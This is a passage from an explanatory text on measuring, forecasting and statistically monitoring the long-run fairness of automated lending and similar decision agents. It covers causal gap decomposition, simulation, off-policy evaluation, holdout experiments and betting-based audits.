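When a gap appears over a run, an overseer will want to know how much of it the agent's decisions caused directly. In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang split the difference in the groups' average total gain in qualifications, such as credit score points, by comparing the real policy with two hypothetical ones. The first refuses everybody. Under the second, people move between states as they do under the real policy, but only the gain they would have made if refused is counted at each step.

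Suppose the average gains are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real policy | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Real movement, gains counted as if refused | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Everybody refused | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The direct effect is the difference between the first two rows. It is 18 points for group A and 8 for group B, so it accounts for 10 points of the 14-point gap. The delayed effect is the difference between the last two rows and accounts for another 3. It arises because earlier loans changed people's positions, which affected how much they gained later. The remaining point would have appeared without any lending, so Lear and Zhang call it spurious.

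In lending simulations with repayment rates estimated from real loan data, two versions of a penalised agent both left smaller gaps in total gains than three existing methods. During training, however, the direct part of the gap changed much more than the delayed part. An agent trained to reduce the total gap may therefore mostly reduce the part that is easiest to fix, leaving the delayed part nearly intact even when the total is low.

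One of the versions also had to satisfy benefit fairness, which requires that people who would gain equally from a loan have equal chances of getting it, whichever group they belong to. This short-term requirement can remove the direct part of the long-term gap only if people who stand to gain a given amount are equally common in both groups over the run. Otherwise, satisfying benefit fairness conflicts with removing that part of the gap.

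Equal gains also preserve the starting gap. In the two-year example, both groups gained 15 points and the 40-point gap remained. Lear and Zhang's extension adds the starting difference to the gap the agent has to close. All of these calculations need a causal model of how loans change people's qualifications, which a lender would have to estimate and an auditor would have to trust.

### The price of fairness in the short and long term

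The price of fairness is the share of the maximum possible profit that a decision-maker gives up to satisfy a fairness rule. Jabbari and Wang calculate it for a rule about the state reached, which requires the groups' average scores to end up within $\alpha$ of each other. They prove that in a single round, the price can come arbitrarily close to 100% as $\alpha$ shrinks, even if the two groups' scores are distributed almost identically.

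Suppose that each group has 1,000 members and only ten people, all in group A, are worth lending to. If the gap in average scores between the groups may not grow, the lender cannot make those ten loans, because they would raise group A's average and lending to group B could not safely raise its average to match. The lender loses all its profit, but that profit would have come from only ten loans, so a price near 100% may be a small sum of money.

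Over many rounds, fairness can cost a lender little if it invests in borrowers who are not yet profitable. In the earlier lending example, borrowers expect to gain score points if their chance of repaying is above two thirds, but the lender breaks even only at 80%. An investing lender also approves the people in between, at an expected loss. Their scores tend to rise until lending to them is profitable, and both groups' scores drift towards the top of the scale. The losses occur only in the early rounds, so they become a negligible share of the lender's profit over a long enough run. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more than a policy of maximising profit in each round.

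The proofs rely on strong assumptions. One version requires defaults to be very rare among the people the lender approves, and their risk of default to fall by at least two thirds with each successful loan. The other drops those conditions but assumes the lender observes many loans to the same person before adjusting the score. If a success adds two points and a failure subtracts one, the formula gives about 70 loans per adjustment in a run of 100 rounds.

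The lender also never lends to people whose scores it expects to fall, so any gap among them remains. Part of the convergence comes from the scale having a maximum score, because once most people in both groups reach it, the group averages have to be close, whatever has happened to people's incomes or savings.

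## Forecasting long-run harm from simulations and logged decisions

An overseer usually has to judge a sequence of decisions before most of them have been made. For example, a regulator reviewing a lending agent can't wait ten years to see how each group's credit scores change. An overseer can instead simulate the agent and the people it affects, estimate its effects from records of past decisions, or try it on a small part of the population.

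### Simulating many possible futures

Yining She and colleagues designed FairSense for developers who have not yet built their system. The developer supplies a dataset that represents the population, a model of how decisions change that population, a fairness measure, and a list of parameters with several possible values each. Some parameters are design choices, such as a lender's approval rule. Others are uncertain facts about the world, such as how many points a default takes off a credit score. A configuration assigns one value to each parameter.

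For each configuration, FairSense simulates the loop round by round. The system makes decisions about the current population, the environment model randomly changes people in response, and the next round starts from the changed population. Chance makes every run different, so FairSense repeats the run with new random draws, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. It stops after $m$ runs, once

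$$\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{m}}<0.05\,\bar F$$

where $\bar F$ is the average long-term unfairness across the runs and $s$ is its standard deviation. If unfairness averages 4 points with a standard deviation of 1 point, this takes 97 runs.

The main score for a run is the largest disparity at any step minus the disparity at the first step. A regression then estimates how much of the variation in this score each parameter explains, alone or in combination with one other. The developer can use this sensitivity analysis to see which choices and uncertainties deserve attention. The method was applied to three cases.

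| Case | Configurations | Runs | Average change in unfairness | Most influential parameter | Variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | 6,844 | Up 3.2 points | Lender's goal: profit alone or equal opportunity | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | 1,780 | From 0.25% to 2.9% | Type of prediction model | 97% |
| Policing | 105 | 2,304 | From 0.7% to 21.5% | Share of crimes discovered outside hot spots | 69% |

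In the lending case, unfairness meant the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. The gap grew less under the profit-maximising lender than under the equal-opportunity lender, much as in the ML-fairness-gym simulations. But the score counts only increases in the gap. A lender that starts with a 30-point gap and keeps it scores zero, while one whose gap grows from 5 points to 10 scores 5, so a developer would also need to check the starting gap.

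In the opioid case, software gives American patients a score for their risk of addiction, which doctors see before they prescribe. A patient who gets too little pain relief may visit more doctors, and the extra visits can raise the score. She and colleagues simulated this with hospital records and compared the average scores of men and women. The gap grew more with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, than with a neural network. The score at which doctors became cautious had very little effect on the gap.

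One study added feedback to Akpinar and colleagues' simulation of policing in Bogotá. Simulated officers discovered 80% to 100% of crimes near predicted hot spots and 20% to 50% elsewhere. The more crimes they discovered elsewhere, the more evenly patrols were allocated between districts.

The percentages in the last column depend on the ranges the developer chose. In the lending case, a default lowered the borrower's score by 16 to 40 points, and the exact number hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues assumed a loss of 150 points, and a range that extended that far might well have made the size of the loss important. Any parameter the developer leaves out counts as explaining 0 percent.

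Running every configuration can be slow, and took almost five days in the policing case. FairSense can instead run a smaller set in which every pair of parameter values appears at least once. In the lending case, 33 configurations produced a similar ranking to the full 768, and took 6 minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

### Writing down the assumed causes

A simulator's assumptions are often buried in its code. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, propose drawing them as a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Every variable also has an equation that gives its value as a function of its causes and a random term. For the lending model of Liu and colleagues, the main equations are

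$$X=f_X(G,U_X),\qquad D=f_D(X,G,U_D),\qquad Y=f_Y(X,G,U_Y)$$

where $X$ is the credit score, $G$ the group, $D$ the lending decision, $Y$ whether the person would repay, and each $U$ a random term. The next score is $X$ plus a gain or minus a loss if the person received a loan, and $X$ otherwise. To forecast a new lending policy, the modeller replaces $f_D$ and leaves the other equations alone.

The graph lets people who don't read code object to the model. For example, a debt adviser could point out that it has no arrow from a loan refusal to the next credit score. Creager and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the arrow from race to credit score treats race as a cause of social position, when society ascribes that position.

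They also used the graph to test the effect of wrong assumptions. In one simulation, an equal-opportunity lender set its thresholds on the false assumption that both groups had the same repayment rate at each score. In another, the simulated borrowers themselves repaid at the wrong rates. Over many rounds, neither error changed the lender's forecast profit much, but both had a larger effect on the forecast changes in each group's scores, especially the second error. A simulator that predicts a lender's profits accurately could therefore still be wrong about the harm to borrowers.

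The same graph can include other institutions. When Creager and colleagues had the credit bureau raise every score below 600 to 600, more minority applicants qualified for loans. If the bank's threshold was under 600, the group's average outcome got worse, because the bank was now lending to people who were unlikely to repay.

### Checking a simulator against events

She and colleagues did not test FairSense's forecasts against real events, and they know of no data that would let them do so for the systems they studied. They found that its results agreed with those of Liu and colleagues on lending and Ensign and colleagues on policing, but this is weak support because they took FairSense's assumptions about those systems from the same research.

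Organ transplantation has better examples because national registries record patients, organs and outcomes. A basic test of a simulator is whether it can reproduce past data. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* reports that its simulated waiting-list size, number of transplants and patscients' ages closely match those from 2006 to 2017. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, report that their model of 2017 to 2019 closely matches national data.

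Forecasting the effects of a new policy is harder, because people may behave differently under it. The German researchers used their model to predict that ending a special programme for older patients would reduce disparities in waiting time for younger adults and worsen older patients' access to transplants. Matching data from the years when the programme existed does not show that this forecast is right. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* explains that a US liver simulator uses data from a time when regions shared less to predict whether an organ will be accepted, so it may exaggerate how much distance discourages people from accepting an organ. *simKAP*, another kidney simulator, matched real data best when it modelled both clinicians' decisions and a changing waiting list.

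The strongest test of a simulator is to publish its forecast, change the policy and compare the forecast with what happens. Transplant researchers have done this at least twice, for the liver and lung simulators. Gunsalus, Rose and colleagues (2024), in *Creating synthetic populations in transplantation*, attribute inaccuracies in past projections to rapid changes in the donors and patients. Researchers also forecast the effects of a new lung scoring system before it began in 2023. But Shin and colleagues report that its initial weights unintentionally disadvantaged patients with blood type O, and the transplant network had to adjust them. A lending simulator whose forecasts haven't been tested this way deserves much less trust, though it can still help a developer decide what to measure.

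### Reweighting past decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from data recorded under another, so it needs no simulator. Suppose that every month for a year, a lender either raised or held each customer's credit limit, and an auditor wants to know how many customers would default under a new policy. With importance weighting, the auditor multiplies each customer's outcome by

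$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{12}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $s_t$ is what the lender knew in month $t$ and $a_t$ is what it did. A customer whose history would have been twice as likely under the new policy counts twice. The average of the weighted outcomes is correct in expectation if the old policy had some chance of making every decision the new one would make, and if the records include everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes.

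Now suppose the old decisions were coin flips and the new policy follows a fixed rule. Each month's ratio is 2 if the coin matched the rule and 0 if it did not. Only 1 history in $2^{12}$, or 4,096, matches for the whole year, so about 24 of 100,000 histories do. If a fifth of the customers belong to group B, about five of those 24 histories are theirs, and a single default among them changes the group's estimated default rate by 20 percentage points. Over two years, the chance that any of the 100,000 histories matches throughout is about 0.6%.

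This problem, known as the curse of horizon, does not come from a lack of variety in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows this using coin flips, which choose every action equally often. The unreliability of the estimate can also be hard to detect. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the true variance of the weights is 2.8 after 4 steps, 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64. When the variance was estimated from 100,000 simulated histories, it was lower at 64 steps than at 32, even though the true variance increases with the number of steps. The histories with enormous weights were too rare to appear in the sample.

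Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, encountered this problem when they used hospital records to evaluate an algorithm's policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Of 3,855 patients in the test data, on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the policy recommended. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging about 15 hours compared with 52 for all patients. One evaluation method ranked a policy of never treating anybody above all the others, because the patients whom doctors had left untreated were less ill to begin with. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to check how many patient histories contribute meaningfully to an estimate and to evaluate only policies close to existing practice. A fairness audit needs enough of these histories in each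 group.

Auditors can partly fix this by matching customers on their current situation instead of their whole history. Suppose the new policy raises the credit limit every month for six months and then holds it, and only the number of earlier raises affects what happens next. For the twelfth month, the auditor can use any customer who had six raises in the first eleven months, in any order, and whose limit the lender then held. If the lender made each decision by coin flip, about 11,300 of the 100,000 customers would qualify. Even the seventh month, which has the fewest matches, would have about 780. But the estimate will be biased if six raises in a row affect people differently from six spread over the year.

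Another remedy combines weighting with prediction. A model predicts the outcome for everyone, and the auditor corrects the average prediction using the weighted errors for people who received the decision being evaluated. Creager and colleagues tried this "doubly robust" method in simulated lending. Its estimates were more accurate for both groups than predictions alone, particularly for low approval thresholds, where the old lender's records contained few loans. The method still required the old lender to have approved some low-scoring applicants by chance.

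Neither remedy addresses effects that pass between people. Standard importance weighting treats each customer's history as separate, so the auditor can't use it to tell whether a new policy would discourage a customer's neighbours from applying.

### A guarantee about later outcomes

The calculation is much easier when a single decision leads to a single later outcome. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced an algorithm for this case called ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness). It needs records of people's characteristics, the old model's decisions and their probabilities, and a later outcome, such as each applicant's savings rate two years after a loan decision.

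ELF splits these records in two and trains a new model on one part. It weights the outcomes in the other part to estimate how a group would fare under the new model, then calculates a cautious lower bound for the group's average. If the bound is above a level $\tau$ that the user chooses, ELF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The probability of returning a model that leaves the group's true average below $\tau$ is at most $\delta$, which the user also chooses.

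For example, suppose group B's average savings rate was 5% under the old model, and a lender sets $\tau$ to 5% and $\delta$ to 10%. The weighted average for the new model is 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With 400 people from group B in the test, the lower bound is 5.1%, so ELF returns the model. With only 100 people, the lower bound falls to 4.6%, which is below $\tau$, so ELF does not return the model.

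The guarantee assumes that a decision has the same effect on a given person whichever model makes it. This is false in Coate and Loury's hiring model, because workers decide whether to train based on the employer's overall standard. The guarantee also assumes that conditions haven't changed since the lender collected the data, but records of two-year outcomes are at least two years old. Weber and colleagues recognise that this assumption may be unreasonable when outcomes take a long time to appear.

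One test of ELF used data about young people leaving foster care in the United States. The models predicted who would find a full-time job, and neither Black nor white young people were supposed to do worse on average than under the old model. In 500 trials at each sample size, ELF never returned a model that failed this requirement. Ordinary logistic regression and three existing fairness methods always failed it for Black people and often or always failed it for white people. With 1,000 records, ELF was less accurate, at 83% against more than 90% for the others, but the difference shrank as the data grew. With about 4,100 records, ELF returned a model in 91% of trials.

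The later outcomes in this test were synthetic, however. In the main experiment, each person's outcome was 0.9 times the model's prediction (1 for a job, 0 for none) plus random variation. A model could therefore pass by making at least as many positive predictions for each race as the old model had. The competing methods were not given this requirement. A positive prediction could never hurt anyone, so the experiment did not test whether ELF can prevent something like overlending. The guarantee also allows disparity to grow, because both groups can do better than before while one improves much more.

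### Lending to people the agent would refuse

No reweighting can recover the results of decisions that a lender never made. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call these gaps "audit blind spots" and propose filling them with a small number of targeted trials. They measure how badly the data match the new policy by

$$\Psi=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

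where $d$ is the share of the new policy's decisions that are of a given type and $q$ is that type's share of the data. A perfect match gives 1, and their upper bound on the squared error of the estimate grows in proportion to $\Psi$.

Suppose 20% of a new policy's decisions would be loans to people with little credit history, but only 1% of the recorded decisions are. Then $\Psi$ is about 4.6. If the auditor adds trial loans to this group until such loans make up 10% of all the data, $\Psi$ falls to about 1.1. In tests on two simulated control tasks and on recorded driving data, the method gave more accurate estimates than using the logs alone or choosing trials in other ways. In lending, though, each trial is a loan to a real person who might default.

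*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German company that granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. These borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those Kreditech had accepted in the usual way. Kreditech normally accepted about 69% of applicants, so if the unscored group was typical of all applicants, the people it normally refused would have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as those it accepted. Selective labels normally hide which good borrowers a scoring model would turn away, but an auditor could identify them in this group by running the model on all 1,967 people.

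A lender can get similar information by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If the lender in the opening example had 100 times as many applicants, it would refuse 11,000 people, of whom 2,500 would have repaid. The audit has to estimate the true positive rate, which is 75% in both groups.

| Share of refused applicants approved | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loans | 110 | 550 |
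| Expected defaults | 85 | 425 |
| Expected net cost to the lender | \$31,500 | \$157,500 |
| Typical range of the estimate for group B | 70% to 81% | 73% to 78% |

The lender's profit on its ordinary loans is \$150,000, so the more precise audit would eliminate it. The audit would also cause 425 people to default, and the disparity it measures turns out to be zero. An auditor could reduce the harm by approving more of the applicants just below the threshold and fewer of the riskiest, then weighting the results to account for the different approval rates. The lender could also agree not to report these defaults to credit bureaus. That would protect borrowers' scores, but the audit could no longer measure how a default affects them.

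Differences in leniency between human decision-makers can sometimes provide the evidence without extra approvals. Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier work that used lenient decision-makers' cases to estimate how often a new model would fail. If a bank assigns applications to its loan officers at random, the lenient officers' borrowers will include people whom strict officers would have refused. This method cannot show how applicants refused by even the most lenient officer would have repaid, and the earlier work did not account for decisions that change later data.

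Lenders also have a commercial reason to be interested. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi and Lessmann (2024) developed a way to estimate how a scoring model would perform on all applicants when repayment records cover only the accepted ones. In their results, using this method to choose acceptance rates raised profit by about 8%.

### Keeping a comparison group under the old policy

Random approvals show who would have repaid, but not how years of lending by the agent affect a population. To measure this, a lender can randomly assign some people to a holdout group, which the old policy continues to serve. After two years, an auditor compares the gap between demographic groups in the holdout with the gap among everyone else. A recession would affect both sets of people, so the comparison separates the agent's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. This is better than scoring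 today's applicants with a copy of the old model, because the people in the holdout have lived under the old policy.

Suppose 100,000 people take part, with 10% in the holdout, and group B makes up a fifth of both the holdout and the remainder. If credit scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, the auditor can measure the agent's effect on the gap to within about 5 points. That would be precise enough to detect changes as large as those in the outcome-curve example, where group A's average rose by 10.5 points under one policy and fell by 6.3 under another.

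The two sides of an experiment also need separate training data, which the Los Angeles policing trial did not have. A lender that retrains its agent on repayments from both sides would weaken its experiment in the same way.

The experiment would also be slow. The credit data that Liu and colleagues used took 18 to 24 months to show who had fallen behind on a debt, and effects on later applications would take longer to appear. A lender that retrains monthly would deploy about 24 versions of its agent in two years, so the experiment would measure the effect of the whole updating process rather than of any single model. An overseer arguably wants to know that effect, but may learn it only after much of the harm has happened.

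A holdout is easiest to justify when nobody knows which policy is better. If early results suggest that the agent is harming one group, continuing the experiment harms more people, and ending it leaves the long-run effect unknown. The old policy may instead be the unfair one, in which case it harms the holdout group.

How the agent treats other people can also affect people in the holdout. If the agent's refusals discourage 10% of group B from applying, and word of them discourages 5% of group B in the holdout, the comparison will show an effect of 5 points instead of 10. Assigning whole towns or branches to one policy reduces this contamination but makes the estimates much less precise. For example, if 40 branches have 2,500 customers each and 1% of the variation in credit scores lies between branches, the 100,000 customers give about as much information about average scores as 3,850 independent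 people would.

Some effects are too widespread for one company to test. In Coate and Loury's model, an employer that changed its standard in half of its branches would see almost no response from workers, even if workers would respond strongly to the same change across the whole labour market.

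## Statistical monitoring of a deployed agent

An experiment with a holdout group can take years, so an overseer will usually want to monitor the agent's decisions in the meantime. Repeating the one-shot audit every month produces too many false alarms. Even if a lender treats two groups equally, a test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding a disparity. Over a year of independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%, and with weekly tests it rises to 93%.

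An auditor who plans exactly twelve tests can keep the overall risk of a false alarm below 5% by running each at a twelfth of that level. A deployed agent has no fixed end date, so its auditor could instead halve the level each month, testing at 2.5% in the first month, 1.25% in the second and so on. But by the twelfth month the level is 0.0012%, and only extremely strong evidence would reach significance. The schedule therefore suits an agent poorly if its disparities may take time to develop.

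### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that an auditor can check after every decision. The test is anytime-valid, meaning its false-alarm rate holds however often the auditor looks at the data.

An imaginary gambler starts with \$1 and bets that the agent favours one of the groups. Each round compares one applicant from group A with one from group B, and the gambler's wealth $K$ changes according to

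$$K_t=K_{t-1}\,\big(1+\lambda_t(D^A_t-D^B_t)\big)$$

where $D$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of wealth that the gambler stakes before seeing the decisions. With a stake of 0.2, wealth rises by 20% when the agent approves only the applicant from group A, falls by 20% when it approves only the one from group B, and otherwise stays the same.

If the approval rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, so the gambler's expected wealth remains \$1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of wealth *ever* reaching \$20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore raise the alarm at \$20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole run.

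Now suppose that the agent approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B. The gambler wins 30% of rounds and loses 20%, so the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

$$0.3\ln 1.2+0.2\ln 0.8\approx 0.0101$$

per round. Wealth has to grow by $\ln 20\approx 3.0$, which takes roughly 300 pairs. A stake of 0.2 is the best fixed bet for these rates. If the rates were 55% and 50%, even the best fixed bet would need about 1,200 pairs, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the wait.

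A real auditor does not know the rates in advance, so Chugg and colleagues' algorithm starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each pair, using only the earlier results. The stake can become negative, which is a bet that the agent favours group B. The algorithm needs some extra data to learn the right bet.

Few auditors would insist on exactly equal rates. To allow a gap of up to 5 points, the auditor splits the \$1 between two games, betting in one that the gap exceeds 5 points in favour of group A and in the other that it does so in favour of group B. The auditor raises the alarm when the stake in either game has grown 40-fold. With rates of 60% and 50%, detecting the gap takes nearly 1,500 pairs instead of 300, so tolerating small gaps makes moderate gaps much slower to detect.

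In experiments with data on credit defaults and the US census, Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a standard test run on successive batches. Without a correction for repeated testing, the standard test was occasionally faster, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. With the halving correction, it was usually slower than betting.

The guarantee against false alarms also holds when the agent is retrained. It requires only that, in each round, the groups have equal approval rates given everything that has happened so far. If a disparity appears later and persists, the test will eventually detect it, but it may miss one that appears and then disappears.

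### Small groups, late outcomes and missing labels

The test can't proceed without data from both groups. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, 300 pairs require about 6,000 applications, and most of those from group A go unused. An auditor can reduce the number of applications needed by comparing the groups' average results in batches. With 19 people from group A for every one from group B, group A's average is much less noisy, and the best fixed bet reaches \$20 after about 160 people from group B, or 3,200 applications.

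Late outcomes cause a longer delay. Suppose 25 people from group B apply each month. The auditor would have 300 pairs for demographic parity after a year. For equal opportunity, only people who would repay count. If these are 40% of group B's applicants, collecting 300 takes 30 months, and the last of them may need another two years to show whether they repay. By then, a lender that retrains monthly has replaced its model more than 50 times. (This also assumes that somebody can find out whether refused applicants would have repaid.)

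The auditor should also wait the same length of time before recording each loan's result. A missed payment can reveal a default within months, while full repayment can be confirmed only at the end of the loan. An auditor who recorded each result as soon as it arrived would see too many defaults at first, and could find a false disparity if one group tended to take longer loans.

Many lenders do not record race, so an auditor may have to guess it from names and addresses. If the guesses are wrong for 20% of people in each of two equally large groups, approval rates of 60% and 50% will look like 58% and 52%. The betting test then needs over 800 pairs instead of 300. These figures assume that the mistakes are unrelated to the lending decisions. If the agent treats people with ambiguous names or addresses differently from others in their group, the guesses can hide a disparity or create a false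 one.

### Monitoring a population that the agent changes

The betting test detects unequal decisions but not a widening gap in credit scores. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents runtime monitors for detecting such a gap. These programs read an agent's decisions as they occur and keep an updated estimate of a fairness measure. When each decision changes the population, a simple average of the scores observed so far mixes old conditions with new ones.

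The monitor corrects for this with a change function $\Delta$, which gives the effect of each event on the group's average. If a repayment raises a borrower's score by one point, for example, it raises the average of a group of $N$ people by $1/N$. The monitor subtracts the accumulated changes from each observed score $x_s$ to estimate the average at the start, then adds the total change back:

$$\hat E_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\Big(x_s-\sum_{r<s}\Delta_r\Big)+\sum_{s<t}\Delta_s$$

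Suppose a group has ten members. The first two applicants have scores of 6 and 4 and both repay, and the third has a score of 5. Each repayment adds 0.1 to the group's average, so subtracting the earlier increases from each score gives 6, 3.9 and 4.8. Their average is 4.9, and adding back the 0.2 from the two repayments gives an estimate of 5.1 for the group's current average.

A lending monitor does this for each group and reports the difference with a margin of error. On a scale from 0 to 10, 10,000 observations per group give a 95% margin of about 0.6 points either way. Henzinger and colleagues ran the monitor on simulated lending from ML-fairness-gym, and its estimates matched the true gap throughout. As in the earlier gym simulations, the long-run result was fairer under the profit-maximising lender. Each update took about 3 microseconds, and the monitor did not require either lender's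 policy or anyone's chance of repaying as inputs.

Their other test used an agent that divides a few units of attention among several locations to discover incidents, as a child-protection service might. Attention to a location reduces later incidents there, and neglect increases them. The monitor tracked how much the chance of discovering an incident differed between two locations, and its estimates were again accurate. However, it received the true number of incidents at each location, including those the agent missed, a number that a police department does not have.

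The monitor also needs a correct change function, which is a demanding requirement. Suppose a default lowers a score by 2 points, but the monitor assumes 1. After 1,000 defaults, spread evenly over time in a group of 1,000, the average has fallen by 2 points, but the monitor will report a fall of about 1.5. More data will narrow the margin of error but won't correct the estimate. The lending monitor also assumes that repayment or default follows immediately and that applicants are a random sample of their group, which fails if discouraged people stop applying.

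The monitor's 95% guarantee also applies to each moment separately. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this "pointwise" guarantee from a "uniform" one, under which all the monitor's intervals are correct at once with 95% probability. An overseer who raises an alarm whenever a pointwise interval excludes zero faces the repeated-testing problem again. Uniform intervals avoid this problem but are wider. For a fixed approval rate and 10,000 decisions, formulas in *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) give a margin of 1.4 percentage points for a pointwise interval and 3.1 for a uniform one.

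### Why past decisions cannot settle the long run

A monitor can tally past decisions however the agent behaves, using only a running average for each group. But these averages can hide a recent change. If a lender approves two groups at the same rate for 9,000 decisions and then at rates 20 percentage points apart for the next 1,000, the overall gap is only 2 points when the mix of applicants stays the same.

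Predicting the long-run result is impossible without assumptions about how the agent and its surroundings change. Cano and colleagues prove this with a counterexample that uses two sequences of coin tosses. One gives tails forever, and the other gives tails for the first $k$ tosses and heads ever after. While only tails have appeared, nobody can tell the sequences apart, yet the long-run share of heads is 0% in the first and 100% in the second. Waiting longer does not help because $k$ can be any number, so the only interval guaranteed to contain the long-run share runs from 0% to 100%. Similarly, a lender could treat both groups equally for years and stop lending to one of them after its next update.

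The table shows what a monitor can estimate under different assumptions. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on the current one.

| Assumption | What a monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| None | The tally of past decisions |
| The approval rate never changes | Past, present and long-run rates |
| Each outcome shifts the rate by a known amount | The current rate and the average so far |
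| A Markov chain with visible states, each of which keeps recurring | Expected results over a set number of future decisions |
| A Markov chain with hidden states that has already settled into its long-run pattern, with a known limit on how slowly it settles | The long-run rate |

The last assumption matters when an agent switches between regimes. Suppose an agent alternates between equally long periods of approving 90% of applicants and approving 10%, starting with 90%. Its long-run approval rate is 50%, but during the first period a monitor that assumed a fixed rate would report 90% with a narrow margin of error. The corrected margin is wider by a factor of $3\sqrt{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps the process may need to settle. If $\tau$ is 100, the margin is 30 times as wide, and the monitor needs 900 times as much data for the same precision. This method doesn't cover an agent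 that is still learning, because such an agent has not settled.

### Searching many groups at once

A national lender may want to monitor hundreds of branches, each with its own stream of data. The standard method runs a betting test on each of the $k$ streams and raises the threshold from \$20 to \$20 times $k$. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies faster ways to combine the evidence.

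Suppose the gambler has \$2 at each of ten branches. No branch is near the standard threshold of \$200, and the average is only \$2, but the product is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, far above the 20 needed to raise the alarm. Multiplying works well when many branches have a small problem. It fails if one branch has reached \$500 and the other nine have fallen to 50 cents, because the product is then below 1. The average in that case is about \$50, which is high enough to raise the alarm. Bharti and colleagues therefore propose a balanced test that adds half the average to half the product. The result is above 20 in both cases.

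In simulations with 250 streams, the balanced test was nearly as fast as the better method whether few or most streams had a problem. When only a few did, the product test had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps. Multiplication requires chance variations in different streams to be independent, which may not hold if the same people apply at several branches. An alarm shows only that at least one branch has a problem, so the auditor still has to find out which.

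An auditor with a small budget can instead choose each case based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) adapts the betting approach to this kind of audit. The auditor looks for any subgroup above a minimum size, such as 5% of cases, where the system's accuracy is below a chosen threshold.

If the threshold is 80% and the auditor bets that a subgroup's accuracy is 50%, each error multiplies wealth by $0.5/0.2=2.5$, and each correct answer multiplies it by $0.5/0.8=0.625$. If half the answers are wrong, about 14 cases are enough to reach \$20. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an auditor who already knew the weak subgroup needed as few as 15 to 25 cases. When Zhou and colleagues tested a language-model system that extracted facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes, the automated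 auditor learned to focus on the categories where the system was least accurate.

Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully certify a pass before the auditor has used up a budget fixed in advance, because the next case might reveal the problem. Even then, a pass means only that this auditor's search found no problem, and in their experiments, weak search methods often passed flawed systems. The test also detects poor performance within a subgroup, not gaps between groups, so it would fail an agent that is equally inaccurate for everyone but pass one that is 99% accurate for one group and 81% for another.

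### Audits of models that will be updated

Ajarra and Basu propose an audit for a lender that already knows what kind of model it wants to use next. The lender gives the auditor the set of models it might adopt and a sample of the current model's decisions. The auditor estimates the current gap in approval rates and looks for models in the set that would preserve it. A "weak" audit finds one such model, and a "strong" audit finds all of them.

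Suppose the lender in the opening example, which approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, is considering several new rules for combining income and credit history. The auditor could apply each rule to the audit sample and list those that keep the approval gap near 10 points. The lender could then switch among the listed rules without waiting months for a new audit. An earlier approach required the updated model to make the same decisions as the original on the audit sample, which allowed little meaningful change.

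Preserving a gap does not make it acceptable, and a rule that approved 20% of one group and 10% of the other would also be on the list. The auditor's approval of a rule also depends on the population the auditor sampled. If the agent changes who applies or their scores, a listed rule may no longer have a 10-point gap. This method therefore suits planned updates better than an agent that continuously changes its own population.

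### From an alarm to its cause

A retrained model and a change in applicants can trigger the same alarm in the betting test, so the alarm does not show which occurred or whether the agent caused the change in applicants. It may also come long after the disparity began, so the most recent update may not be the cause.

An auditor can prepare for this by combining the betting test with Ceross and Zhu's comparison of old and new models. A second gambler bets on the difference between the live agent's gap and the old model's gap. If this gambler's wealth reaches \$20, the updates have changed how the agent treats the groups. If only the first test raises an alarm, a change in the applicants is a more likely explanation, though the second test may need more data. The auditor would still need something like a holdout group to find out whether the agent itself had changed the applicants.

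### Overriding the agent's decisions

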